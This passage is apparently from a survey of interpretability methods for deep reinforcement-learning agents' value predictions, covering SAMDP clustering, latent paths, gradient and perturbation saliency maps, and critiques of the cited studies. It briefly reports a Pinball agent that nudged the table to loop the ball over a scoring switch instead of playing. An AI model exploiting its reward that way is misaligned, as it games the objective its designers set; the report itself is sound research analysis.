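The criteria conflict. In Breakout, for example, a larger window made the transitions simpler but the clusters less compact. To choose a model, the researchers ranked all the candidates on each criterion and moved down the four lists together until one candidate had appeared in all of them.

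Ben Zrihem and colleagues had used only entropy, with 20 clusters and w = 2. In their Breakout model, a cluster with one main exit corresponded to a clear activity, carving the left tunnel. Clusters with many exits had blurry average images and no obvious purpose.

To test significance, Baram and colleagues built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none beat the chosen model on any criterion. This is a weak test because random clusters ignore both position and time, so almost any method that groups neighbouring states should do better. The comparison doesn't show that the network has learned skills, and the researchers acknowledge that artefacts of the clustering method affect the skills they find.

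### Calculating values from the model

A SAMDP also makes it possible to calculate values from the rewards and transitions. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that cluster A always leads to cluster B, which always leads to a terminal cluster C. Going from A to B takes 10 steps and brings a discounted reward of 2. Going from B to C takes 5 steps and brings a discounted reward of 3. Nothing follows C, so v(C) = 0. The other two values are:

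v(B) = 3 + 0.99⁵ × 0 = 3

v(A) = 2 + 0.99¹⁰ × 3 ≈ 4.71

This explains the value of A by splitting it over time. Of the 4.71, 2 comes from rewards on the way to B and 2.71 comes from what happens after B.

When a cluster has several exits, its value is an average over them:

v(i) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (Rᵢⱼ + γ^kᵢⱼ v(j))

Rᵢⱼ is the reward of the skill from i to j and kᵢⱼ is its length. Let r be the vector of average skill rewards, one for each cluster, and let γ^k P be the matrix whose entries are γ^kᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ. The equations for all the clusters then become:

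v = r + γ^k P v

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γ^k P)v = r, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore:

v = (I − γ^k P)⁻¹ r

All three papers print this formula with a plus sign instead of a minus. In the example, this would give v(A) = 2 − 2.71 = −0.71, a negative value in a game with only positive rewards. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since values calculated with it would be unlikely to match the network's predictions as well as the papers report.

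### How well the model agrees with the agent

The main check compares v, the network's average prediction in each cluster, with the values from the model:

Value error = ‖v − v_SAMDP‖ / ‖v‖

If the network's averages in the example were 4.5 for A and 3.2 for B, the error would be about 0.05. Zahavy and colleagues report that the two sets of values are very similar and conclude that the model fits the data well.

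Some of this agreement probably follows from using the predicted value as a clustering feature. If two routes pass through the same cluster equally often, and one leads to a reward of 10 and the other to nothing, the model's expected value is 5 in both cases because it has no memory of the route. The network may correctly predict about 10 on one route and 0 on the other. Clustering on value splits that cluster in two and removes the disagreement. The network's predictions therefore help determine which situations the model separates. The value error is also one of the four criteria for choosing the model, so the chosen model's low error is partly a result of the selection.

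But the model and the network could still disagree, because the model's values come from rewards the agent actually collected. If the network's predictions were all 5 too high, rescaling would remove the shift, so the clusters and the model's values would stay the same and the error would be large. Baram and colleagues describe the match as a high correlation, which would miss such a shift. This matters because DQNs tend to overestimate values. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since the model's value applies to the moment the agent enters a cluster and the network's value is an average over the whole visit.

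A fairer test would leave the value out of both the clustering and the selection, then compare the two sets of values on new episodes. Zahavy and colleagues tried other features, including the activations without t-SNE, but kept the three-feature version because it was fast and gave good results.

Two other checks depend less on the network's predictions. For each cluster, the researchers used the model to find the best exit, the one with the highest Rᵢⱼ + γ^kᵢⱼ v(j), and measured how often the agent took it in each episode. In most clusters, taking it more often went with a higher total reward. They also found the best exits from one set of episodes and compared them with the agent's transitions in another set. The best exits matched the highest-scoring episodes more closely than the lowest-scoring ones. The model therefore captures some of what separates good episodes from bad ones, but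 these checks are evidence about the return, not about how the network computes its prediction.

### Stopping bad episodes early

The same idea led to an "eject button". The researchers built a SAMDP from 100 episodes, then estimated its transition probabilities once from the highest-scoring episodes and once from the lowest-scoring ones. In 60 new episodes, they matched each state to the nearest cluster and tracked which set of probabilities made the path so far more likely. When the low-scoring set became more likely, they ended the episode. Baram and colleagues give the average scores:

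| Game | All episodes | Episodes not ejected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | 36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | 20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | 4.7% |

The second average is higher because it leaves out some episodes, not because the agent played better. No human or second agent took over to finish the ejected episodes. The gains do show that an episode's path through the clusters gives some warning of a poor score. To judge whether the warning is useful, one would also need to know how many good episodes the method ejected and how early it ejected the bad ones. Ejecting episodes just before the agent loses its last life would raise these averages even though the warning would come too late to be useful.

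### Imagined paths coloured by value

Later studies follow agents in other ways, but most leave out the value prediction. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. Its agent uses DreamerV2, an algorithm that trains a network, called a world model, to predict what will happen next. From one observation, the agent can generate an imagined path with a latent state, an action, a reward and a value prediction at every step.

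The agent forages in two patches of apples. On its nth step in a patch it receives a reward of 30e^(−0.01n), which falls from 30 to about 11 after 100 steps, and the patch darkens as the reward falls. The agent has to decide when to leave for the other patch. Fonseca and colleagues used the trained model to simulate 50 steps ahead, compared with 15 during training. They took 20,000 latent states of 1,024 numbers each, projected them with t-SNE and coloured them by predicted value. Predicted values were highest where the patch was still rich and lowest where the other patch was out of view.

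This traces value, although the figure plots states, not paths. The pattern is sensible but hard to interpret because the patch darkens, and a latent state that recorded only the patch's colour would produce much the same map. The training setup also passes rewards through a tanh function, which keeps them below 1. Without some scaling beforehand, rewards of 30 and 11 would both become almost exactly 1, and the critic's values for a fresh patch and a half-used one could differ only because good rewards last longer in the fresh patch.

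Imagined paths would allow a more direct check of the critic. Its first prediction should roughly equal the discounted rewards along the path plus the discounted value at the end. A mismatch would show that the critic is inconsistent with the world model, but the check can't show whether the real game behaves as the model predicts.

### Latent paths without values

In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) studied Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up the hill on the right. The agent receives −1 for every step and 100 at the goal. They ran the agent from 100 starting states and recorded the 64 activations in the last hidden layer of the actor. They reduced these to 13 dimensions with PaCMAP and then applied TRACLUS, which cuts each trajectory wherever it changes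 direction sharply and groups the resulting segments by distance and angle. One episode can therefore pass through many clusters.

Clustering produced 42 clusters in the reduced space, compared with 17 in the original one, where several clusters mixed different behaviours. Remman and Lekkas then looked at the region where the car has barely enough energy to reach the goal directly. In one cluster, the car accelerated to the right as if to go straight up, then turned back. Forcing it to accelerate left on the first step got it to the goal five steps sooner, raising the total reward from 17 to 22. From another starting state, forcing it to accelerate right for three steps raised the total from 37 to 41.

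These interventions confirm that the agent chose poorly in two cases. They don't show that the latent clusters were needed to find those mistakes, and Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that watching the agent might have been enough in such a simple game. The study explains only the agent's behaviour, although the training algorithm, soft actor-critic, also learns value predictions. Plotting these predictions along the same paths could have shown whether the critic recognised the mistakes.

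Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, tracked a different quantity, the local dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the latent states around a point spread out. In an evenly filled region of dimension n, the number of states within a distance r grows like rⁿ. Doubling r multiplies the count by 4 in two dimensions and by 8 in three. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope n:

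log N(r) ≈ constant + n log r

The agent was a transformer trained with PPO to collect two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. Curry and colleagues recorded 250 episodes, about 4,500 screens in all, and fitted the line around each latent state using its 50th to 90th nearest neighbours. Most states had a local dimension between 6 and 10, and the highest were around 21. The dimension tended to be low at the start of the game and when there were few spotlights, and high when the screen was crowded.

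The local dimension rose and fell within an episode. In the two episodes they describe in detail, it spiked around the time the agent collected each coin and when a spotlight made the agent choose between fleeing and going for the coin. They suggest that local dimension may be related to reward and to how uncertain the policy is.

This is an interesting idea, but the evidence is thin. An average episode lasted 18 steps and contained two coins, so most steps are close to a coin, and a few spikes could easily coincide with one by chance. The estimate also depends on small differences in distance. For a dimension of 10, the 90th neighbour is only about 6% further away than the 50th, and for a dimension of 20, about 3%. Most importantly for explaining values, the paper doesn't report the critic's output at the spikes, although the network produces it and the comparison would be simple.

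### Paths through screens and movements

Other methods don't use the agent's latent states. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) describes one designed for people without reinforcement learning expertise. It trains a separate autoencoder on game screens, clusters the compressed screens by similarity and time, and turns each cluster into one representative image. An episode becomes a short chain of images, which users can view as a map or in order along a slider.

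Nine people watched an animation of an Atari game and picked the matching episode out of six, using either full animations or the shortened paths. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays, but nine people are too few to show that they work equally well. Participants used the slider more than the map. They could solve the task by comparing screens, without understanding anything about the agent. As with Pandev's maps, the latent space comes from the autoencoder, so the paths can't explain a value prediction.

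Path tracing suits walking robots because their movements repeat. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) recorded 5,000 steps of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They projected the 17 numbers that describe its posture and speed with UMAP and clustered the result, choosing the number of clusters that made the next cluster most predictable. This gave ten clusters, which they treated as phases of the gait. Nine of the phases each had a usual successor, which followed more than 70% of the time. From the tenth, an airborne phase numbered 5, the robot returned to phase 0 in about half of the cases and continued to phase 6 in 45%, so the gait has a short loop and a long one. A simple model fitted to the agent's actions linked the longer loop to how fast the body was rotating.

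The method didn't carry over well to other robots. One reason is that the next cluster is also easy to predict if the robot almost always stays where it is, so the criterion rewards clusters that are too large. Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, addressed this by clustering on the state, action, next state and next action together, and by choosing the number of clusters with a new score:

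C = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − Pᵢᵢ) max Pᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the share of steps spent in phase i, Pᵢᵢ is the probability of staying there, and the maximum is over the other phases j. The score rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for the four-legged Ant, from 0.78 to 0.85 for HalfCheetah and from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D. Some of this increase is expected, because the method selects for the score and its features already include the next step. A separate measure of whether the path circles the centre of the map in one direction also improved for all three robots.

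Walker2D's tiny score could come from long phases rather than an irregular gait. If every phase lasted seven steps and always led to the same next phase, Pᵢᵢ would be 6/7 and the score would be (1/7)², or about 0.02. The formula penalises long phases twice, so its scores aren't comparable between robots that move at different rhythms.

Both studies describe the phases as structure that the policy has learned internally. However, the clusters come from the robot's movements and actions, which an observer could record without access to the network, so the paths show only behaviour. The agents were trained with TD3, an actor-critic method that learns Q values, so a researcher could add the predicted value of each phase and check, for example, whether it drops when the robot enters the longer loop.

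## Saliency from gradients

Tracking a value prediction through an episode shows when it rises or falls, but not which parts of the screen cause the change. A gradient map marks the pixels where a very small change would alter the prediction most. It takes little computation, and several other kinds of saliency map build on it.

### From the expansion to the map

If the value were a linear function of the pixels, V(x) = w·x + b, the weights w would show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular screen x₀ it behaves almost as if it were. The first-order Taylor expansion gives this local approximation:

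V(x) ≈ V(x₀) + ∇V(x₀)·(x − x₀)

The gradient ∇V(x₀) has one entry for each number in the input. The entry ∂V/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the value changes with xᵢ when the other inputs stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a first-order Taylor expansion of an image classifier's class scores and plotted the absolute value of each gradient entry. The same method works for a critic's output or a Q value.

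Backpropagation computes the gradient. This algorithm normally finds how each weight affects the training error, but here the weights stay fixed and it computes the derivative of V with respect to each pixel. A single backward pass gives all 28,224 derivatives for an Atari input, which form one map for each of the four frames.

Suppose V = 2x₁x₂, with pixel values x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.1. Then V is 0.1 and its gradient is (0.2, 1). Raising x₂ by 0.01 adds 0.01 to V, while raising x₁ by the same amount adds only 0.002, so the second pixel would be five times as bright on the map.

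But setting either pixel to 0 lowers the value by the same amount, 0.1. The gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, not the effect of removing something. It can be zero for a very important object if the value has levelled off, a problem called saturation that integrated gradients are designed to address. It can also be large in an empty part of the screen, because the value would change if something started to appear there. Since most maps show absolute values, a bright spot may mark something that raises or lowers the prediction.

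Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared gradient saliency with the effect of removing whole objects. They computed the gradient of Q(s, a) for the action the agent chose, then painted over one object at a time with the background colour and recorded the change in Q. In a Ms. Pacman screen where the agent went right, the gradient map showed only a vague region. The object map ranked the objects and gave each a sign, positive if the object raised Q.

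### Separate maps for value and advantage

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a Q-network that computes the value and the advantages separately. Its convolutional layers feed two streams, one that outputs a single V(s) and one that outputs an A(s, a) for each of the m actions. The network then combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (1/m) Σ A(s, a′)

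With this design, researchers can examine what affects the value separately from what affects the choice of action. Wang and colleagues computed |∇V(s)| for the value stream and |∇A(s, a\*)| for the advantage stream, where a\* is the action with the highest advantage, and overlaid both on frames from the driving game Enduro.

In the first of the two moments shown, no cars were close ahead. The value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and also the score. The advantage map was nearly blank, since steering hardly matters on an empty road. In the second moment, a car was immediately in front, and the advantage map highlighted it. These maps are what one would hope to see, because a car on the horizon affects future reward long before it affects which way to steer.

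Wang and colleagues found that in Seaquest, a trained Double DQN's Q values for the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average value was about 15. Most of what goes into a Q value is probably common to all the actions, so a map of a single Q value could easily hide the difference between them.

The names of the two streams are slightly misleading. Averaging the formula over all the actions cancels the advantage terms, so V(s) is the average of the Q values. If the Q values are 0.5 and 0.9, the value stream outputs 0.7, although an agent that always takes the better action should expect 0.9. Adding the same amount to every A(s, a) leaves the Q values unchanged, so the advantage map could highlight pixels that have no effect on any Q value. Subtracting the average advantage before taking the gradient would prevent this. Two frames from one game are too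 few to show how consistent the pattern is.

### Does the network use the score?

It is odd that the value map highlights the score, because the score records past rewards while the value predicts future ones. When Zahavy and colleagues plotted the gradient of their DQNs' value over screens from several games, it also highlighted the score pixels. They concluded that the network bases its value estimates on those pixels.

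Zahavy and colleagues suspected that overfitting to the score digits harms the agent. Breakout has two identical walls of bricks worth 448 points each, and only the score distinguishes the second from the first. The best agents of the time reached about 450 of the possible 896 points, as if they could clear the first wall but not the second. An agent that has overfitted to the digits might fail to recognise the second wall because the score is unfamiliar. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without the score pixels to test this.

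The gradient shows that changing the score pixels slightly would change the prediction, but not that the score stops the agent from clearing the second wall. The agent tends to get stuck with a few bricks left, which could itself produce scores near 450. It may also be right to use the score. A new wall appears after the first is cleared but not after the second, so a correct value function should give different values to the two walls when they are nearly cleared, and only the score distinguishes them.

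Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment on Sonic the Hedgehog, with 47 training levels and 11 unseen test levels. Their saliency maps, which used blurring instead of gradients, highlighted the scoreboard and timer. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the training target of 5,000 reward, presumably by memorising the levels. The scoreboard did make these agents generalise worse, since covering it with a black rectangle during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

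In Amidar, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) found that different changes to the displayed score hurt the agent to different degrees, while the saliency maps stayed much the same. Breakout seems to be different. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the colour of the score display had no measurable effect on the rewards of agents trained with four different algorithms.

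These experiments all measured reward, but Zahavy and colleagues made a claim about the value prediction. The score could affect that prediction without affecting play. Testing their claim directly would require changing the score digits on an otherwise fixed screen and recording the new value prediction.

### Four variations on the gradient

Researchers developed several other backward-pass methods for image classifiers. These methods can explain a value prediction if the pass starts from V, or from a single Q value, instead of a class score.

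Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's own value:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂V/∂xᵢ

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that this is the first-order Taylor estimate of each pixel's contribution relative to an all-zero input, which for a game is usually a black screen. In the example above, both pixels get 0.1, which matches the effect of removing either one, but they add up to 0.2, twice the actual value, because the method leaves out the interaction between them. A black pixel always gets zero, so the method can't highlight a black area where an enemy is about to appear.

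Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes how the backward pass goes through a ReLU, the function that replaces negative activations with zero. If g is the signal arriving from the layer above and z is the unit's input, the signal passed down is:

g × [z > 0] × [g > 0]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The ordinary gradient uses only the first bracket. The second bracket also blocks every unit with a negative backward signal, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. This gives cleaner pictures, but the result is no longer the derivative of the value and omits some of the evidence for a low value. If the last layer's weights are (0.3, −0.5, 0.1), the second hidden unit lowers the value whenever it is active, yet guided backpropagation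 drops it at the first step. Running the method on −V as well would recover what that unit responds to.

Grad-CAM, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced, stops at a convolutional layer instead of going all the way back to the pixels. Each filter k in that layer produces a grid of activations Aᵏ. The method averages the gradient over the Z positions in the grid to get one weight per filter, then adds up the weighted grids and removes negative results:

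αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂V/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The map is coarse. In the standard DQN, the last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell stands for a block of about 12 by 12 pixels on the 84 by 84 screen. The averaging is a more serious problem for games, where the position of an object often determines whether it helps or harms the player. If a filter detects enemies, and an enemy on the left raises the value as much as one on the right lowers it, the average is zero and both enemies disappear from the map. The final ReLU also hides regions whose total contribution to the value is negative.

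Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself instead of measuring how the output changes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed it as a way to split a prediction among the pixels. It starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to V, then passes relevance down one layer at a time:

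Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here qᵢⱼ measures how much unit i contributes to unit j in the layer above. Each unit passes on all of its relevance, so the pixels' shares should add up to V. The choice of q makes a large difference. Suppose that three units contribute 0.6, 0.4 and −0.25 to a value of 0.75. If q is the contribution itself, they receive those same amounts. A common alternative counts only positive contributions, which gives the units 0.45, 0.3 and 0. Both sets add up to 0.75, but only the first shows that the third unit lowered the prediction. The first rule, with a small constant ε added to the denominator for stability, is called ε-LRP. *A General Taylor Framework* proves that ε-LRP gives the same result as gradient times input in a ReLU network, so those two maps can't serve as independent checks on each other.

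### How the methods fared on game-playing agents

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) compares the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and three combinations of these on Breakout and Seaquest. The agents included dueling DQNs and actor-critics, some with a memory layer.

The plain gradient was so noisy that the researchers considered it very poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation gave the best and steadiest maps in both games. In Seaquest, it picked up the oxygen bar and the collected divers, both of which Grad-CAM missed. Grad-CAM worked best on the first convolutional layer, and its maps were often inverted, highlighting everything except the objects. It showed the paddle in Breakout better than guided backpropagation did. Neither Grad-CAM nor a variant of it visibly showed which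 objects had influenced the agent's choice of action.

The maps of the two streams broadly agreed with those of Wang and colleagues. In Breakout, the value map was stronger around the gap at the top of the wall, and the advantage map was slightly stronger on the paddle. In Seaquest, the value map highlighted the oxygen bar, although the agent had never learned to surface. Rosynski and colleagues suggest that this network had connected low oxygen with the end of the episode but had not learned how to respond.

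The most convincing results came from debugging. One faulty dueling network scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, about as well as a similar network without the fault, so the fault was not apparent from its score. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream, where Rosynski and colleagues then found two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams. In another agent, the gradients vanished completely, which led them to layers that were not learning. A Grad-CAM variant showed recognisable objects after 325 episodes of training, whereas the rewards did not show that the agent was learning until about 1,500 episodes.

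Their ranking of the methods is less secure because they judged the maps by eye. They called a map stable if its highlights appeared in most frames, but this does not show whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. They also argue that guided backpropagation is not merely an edge detector in reinforcement learning, although earlier work had found that it was one for image classifiers. They did not repeat that work's test, which randomises the network's weights to see whether the map changes.

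### Following saliency through training

A single map is easy to over-interpret, and averaging over many screens and comparing the same agent at different stages of training provides more evidence. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, did this for Breakout with LRP. They divided the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average over the whole frame and tracked this ratio over six training runs. The maps highlighted first the ball, then increasingly the paddle, and finally the corners where the agent digs its tunnels.

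In the same study, the saliency maps for a well-trained Pinball agent highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. This led to a discovery about its behaviour. Watching the games showed that the agent never used the flippers and instead nudged the table so that the ball passed back and forth over one switch indefinitely, without triggering the tilt penalty.

Beylier and colleagues made this approach more systematic. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. A2C and PPO are actor-critic algorithms, and QR-DQN is a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns. All the networks had the same structure up to the last hidden layer, which had 512 units.

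The analysis used 50 fixed screens per game in which every labelled object was visible and none overlapped. For each screen, a first LRP pass found the hidden units that together carried 90% of the output's relevance. A second pass traced each of those units back to the pixels. Summing the pixel relevance within each object, weighted by the relevance of the units, gave a profile with one number per object. Because the screens never changed, any change in an agent's profile had to come from its weights.

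In Breakout, relevance first moved from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle for all four algorithms, before the rewards improved noticeably. Later, the bricks' share of relevance climbed to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, the rewards of DQN and QR-DQN fell by close to 100% at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO were almost unaffected.

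The size of the replay buffer, a DQN's memory of past steps, explains part of the difference. Beylier and colleagues varied it from 100 to 1,000,000 steps, with three agents for each size. The bricks' share was around 25% with small buffers and 60% with large ones. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect on QR-DQN was weaker.

This experiment is much stronger evidence than a handful of maps, because a prediction based on the maps held up when the researchers changed the game. But the comparison between algorithms may mix different outputs. A DQN outputs Q values, while the paper describes LRP as starting from the network that represents the agent's policy, which for A2C and PPO suggests the actor. The remaining bricks matter a great deal for predicting reward and much less for moving the paddle, so the difference in outputs could explain some of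 the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the buffer changed the bricks' share even among DQNs. The preference also appeared in gradient maps that started from the last hidden layer and used neither output.

In all four games, profiles differed more between algorithms than within them. A score for this separation, where 0 means none and 1 means complete, ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pacman. The reported p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible for a test with 99 random shuffles.

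Beylier and colleagues used a custom version of Pong to change the rewards without changing the screen. When a second ball brought no reward, most of the relevance was on the first ball, but agents never learned to ignore the second completely. When hitting the second ball also earned a reward, most of the relevance moved to it. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, agents most often went for the one with more relevance.

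The exact percentages are less reliable than the patterns. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong considerably raised its share of the total before any training. The gradient, a smoothed gradient and a blurring method each assigned more than 60% of the total to the background, while LRP assigned less to both the background and the agent's score. Beylier and colleagues suggest that when the paddle is near the top of the screen, its blurry highlight spills onto the digits. This could also have exaggerated the score's importance in earlier gradient maps.

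### Value gradients as a training signal

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use value gradients to train a network rather than to explain one. Their agents, like those Touati and colleagues compared, learn from data without rewards and must then pursue a new task immediately. Such agents often work well from exact positions and speeds but much worse from images. Sun and colleagues found that the encoders of image-based agents responded to parts of the image that had little to do with how the robot moves.

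These agents predict successor features ψ, the discounted sum of the state features that they expect to encounter. A vector z describes the task, and the value of an action is:

Q = ψ(f(o), a, z)·z

Here o is the image and f is the encoder. The method takes the gradient of Q with respect to o, keeps the pixels with the largest gradients and masks the rest, which gives a second image, o_α. It then trains the encoder on two tasks: predicting the next latent state s′ from the current image and the action, and working out which action led from one state to the next. If D and I are the networks that make these two predictions, the losses for the masked image are:

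L_D2 = ‖D(f(o_α), a) − s′‖²

L_I2 = ‖I(f(o_α), s′) − a‖²

The total loss adds two losses for the full image to the same two losses, multiplied by a weight β, for an image containing only the pixels that most affect the value. The encoder therefore has to capture the robot's movement even from those pixels alone.

In a task where a simulated walker has to stand up, the values predicted by an existing image-based method correlated only weakly with the actual returns. The correlation was strong with the new encoder and for an agent that received exact positions and speeds. The full system, which also uses a new kind of policy, generalised better than earlier methods across 16 control tasks.

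The improvement in the walker task doesn't show how much the saliency maps contributed, because the new encoder also trains on the full image. Setting β to zero would separate the two effects, and replacing the mask with a random one would show whether the choice of pixels matters. Because the mask comes from a value function that depends on the encoder, an encoder that initially responds to the wrong pixels could produce masks that keep those pixels. The losses on the full image probably limit this problem, since they don't depend on the mask.

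## Saliency from blurring or removing parts of the screen

Perturbation methods blur, cover or delete part of the screen, run the network again and record how much its output changes. These edits are much larger than the tiny input changes whose effect a gradient measures. The methods use only inputs and outputs, so they also work on programs without gradients, such as the chess engine Stockfish. They need an extra run for every part of the screen they test.

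### Blurring one patch at a time

It is hard to hide part of a screen without adding something new. A grey square over the ball removes the ball, but it also adds four edges that the network may respond to. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a local blur instead. They blur the whole frame I to get a copy A, then mix the two using a mask M centred on one pixel:

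I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. It falls to about 14% of its peak 10 pixels from the centre, so a ball at the centre blurs while most of the screen hardly changes.

The critic and the actor each get their own score:

S_V = ½(V(I) − V(I′))²

S_π = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here u is the output of the actor's last layer, with one number per action, before a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used u because it gave sharper maps than the probabilities. The drawback is that the score can be positive even when the probabilities stay the same. For example, adding 1 to all four numbers in a game with four actions gives a score of 2.

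The agents were actor-critics with a memory layer, and each received one 80 by 80 frame at a time. Testing every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 blurs per frame. The maps show the critic's scores in red and the actor's in blue.

The critic's score doesn't show whether blurring raised or lowered the predicted value. Suppose the predicted value is 4.0, and blurring one object lowers it to 3.4 while blurring another raises it to 4.6. Both objects score ½ × 0.6² = 0.18 and appear equally red, although the first was raising the estimate and the second was lowering it. Squaring also exaggerates large effects, since half the change, 0.3, gets only a quarter of the score, 0.045. Plotting V(I) − V(I′) would avoid both problems without extra computation.

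Like gradient times input, the method also can't highlight an empty black area, because blurring it changes nothing.

Finally, the method blurs only the current frame, while the network's memory still holds information from earlier ones. An important object can therefore get a low score if the current frame's view of it added little to what was already in memory.

### What the critic's and actor's maps showed

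In Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic's saliency map was almost blank before tunnelling began. 20 frames later, it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it continued to do so for the next 70 frames. They had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game, and concluded from these maps that the agent switches abruptly into a "tunneling mode".

This fits Zahavy and colleagues' finding that a DQN's predicted value rises as the agent digs. But some of the brightening could come from the value being larger. If blurring the region always changed the value by 10%, the score would be 0.02 when the value is 2 and 0.08 when it is 4. The map alone also can't show that the tunnel itself matters, so *Exploratory Not Explanatory* tested such claims by changing the game.

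During training, the actor's map came to highlight the ball and paddle, while the critic's came to highlight the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes. The actor and critic share every layer except the last, so this difference must come from how the last layer weights the same latent state. The difference makes sense because the agent needs to know where the ball is to move the paddle, and a nearly finished tunnel means the agent can expect many rewards.

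In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted a new target while the critic's map still highlighted an alien that the agent had just destroyed. The critic's highlight moved to the new target shortly before the shot hit it. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent aims at individual aliens instead of firing into dense groups, which they hadn't been able to tell from watching it play. The timing is plausible, since the agent has to line up a shot before the reward is close. The highlight on the destroyed alien is harder to explain, because its reward should no longer be part of the prediction.

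Their interpretation of the Pong agent is more doubtful. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, and did not highlight the ball. After the winning shot, the highlights centred on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits a predictable opponent, and that it would not be robust against other opponents.

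Another explanation is that the network has a memory. If that memory holds information about the ball from many earlier frames, blurring the ball in one frame may change very little. In a separate experiment, the researchers shrank the memory vector by 1%, which affected the Pong and Breakout policies most just before the ball reached the paddle. They warn that any disturbance might matter most at that moment. Still, the agent may have been using the ball's position all along. Blurring the ball in several consecutive frames would help to settle this.

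The actor's maps were also useful for studying agents that played badly. In Ms. Pacman, they highlighted the maze's corridors but neither the ghosts nor Pac-Man, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent received no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost. A good critic should still lower its estimate when a ghost is near, because losing a life can cut off later rewards. The researchers left the critic's maps out of this part of the study, so we don't know whether this agent's critic did so.

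Beylier and colleagues note that most studies of this kind interpret a few maps from a single agent by eye. They also describe a more quantitative study, in which the perturbation maps of PPO agents grew more similar to human players' gaze as the agents improved. This similarity gives some reason to trust the maps, but a person and a network could rely on the same object in different ways. More generally, *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) notes that nobody can confirm a heatmap of a deep network without knowing what the network's output actually depends on.

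### A cue planted on the screen

One way around this problem is to build an agent whose reasons are known. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame and trained new agents to copy a strong expert's policy, using supervised learning instead of rewards. For one set of agents, the brightness of these pixels showed the expert's most likely action, while for the control agents they were random.

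After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level. Some could copy from the hint pixels, and the researchers, who called these agents overfit, couldn't distinguish them from the others by watching them. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders), and highlighted the hint pixels for the overfit agents.

The control agents make this a good test, since a method that highlighted any odd-looking pixels would have done so for both kinds of agent. But the cue was easy to find, because it was small, stood apart from everything else and revealed the answer. The training also targeted the policy, so the test supports the actor's maps more than the critic's. An equivalent test for the critic would use hint pixels that encode the future return.

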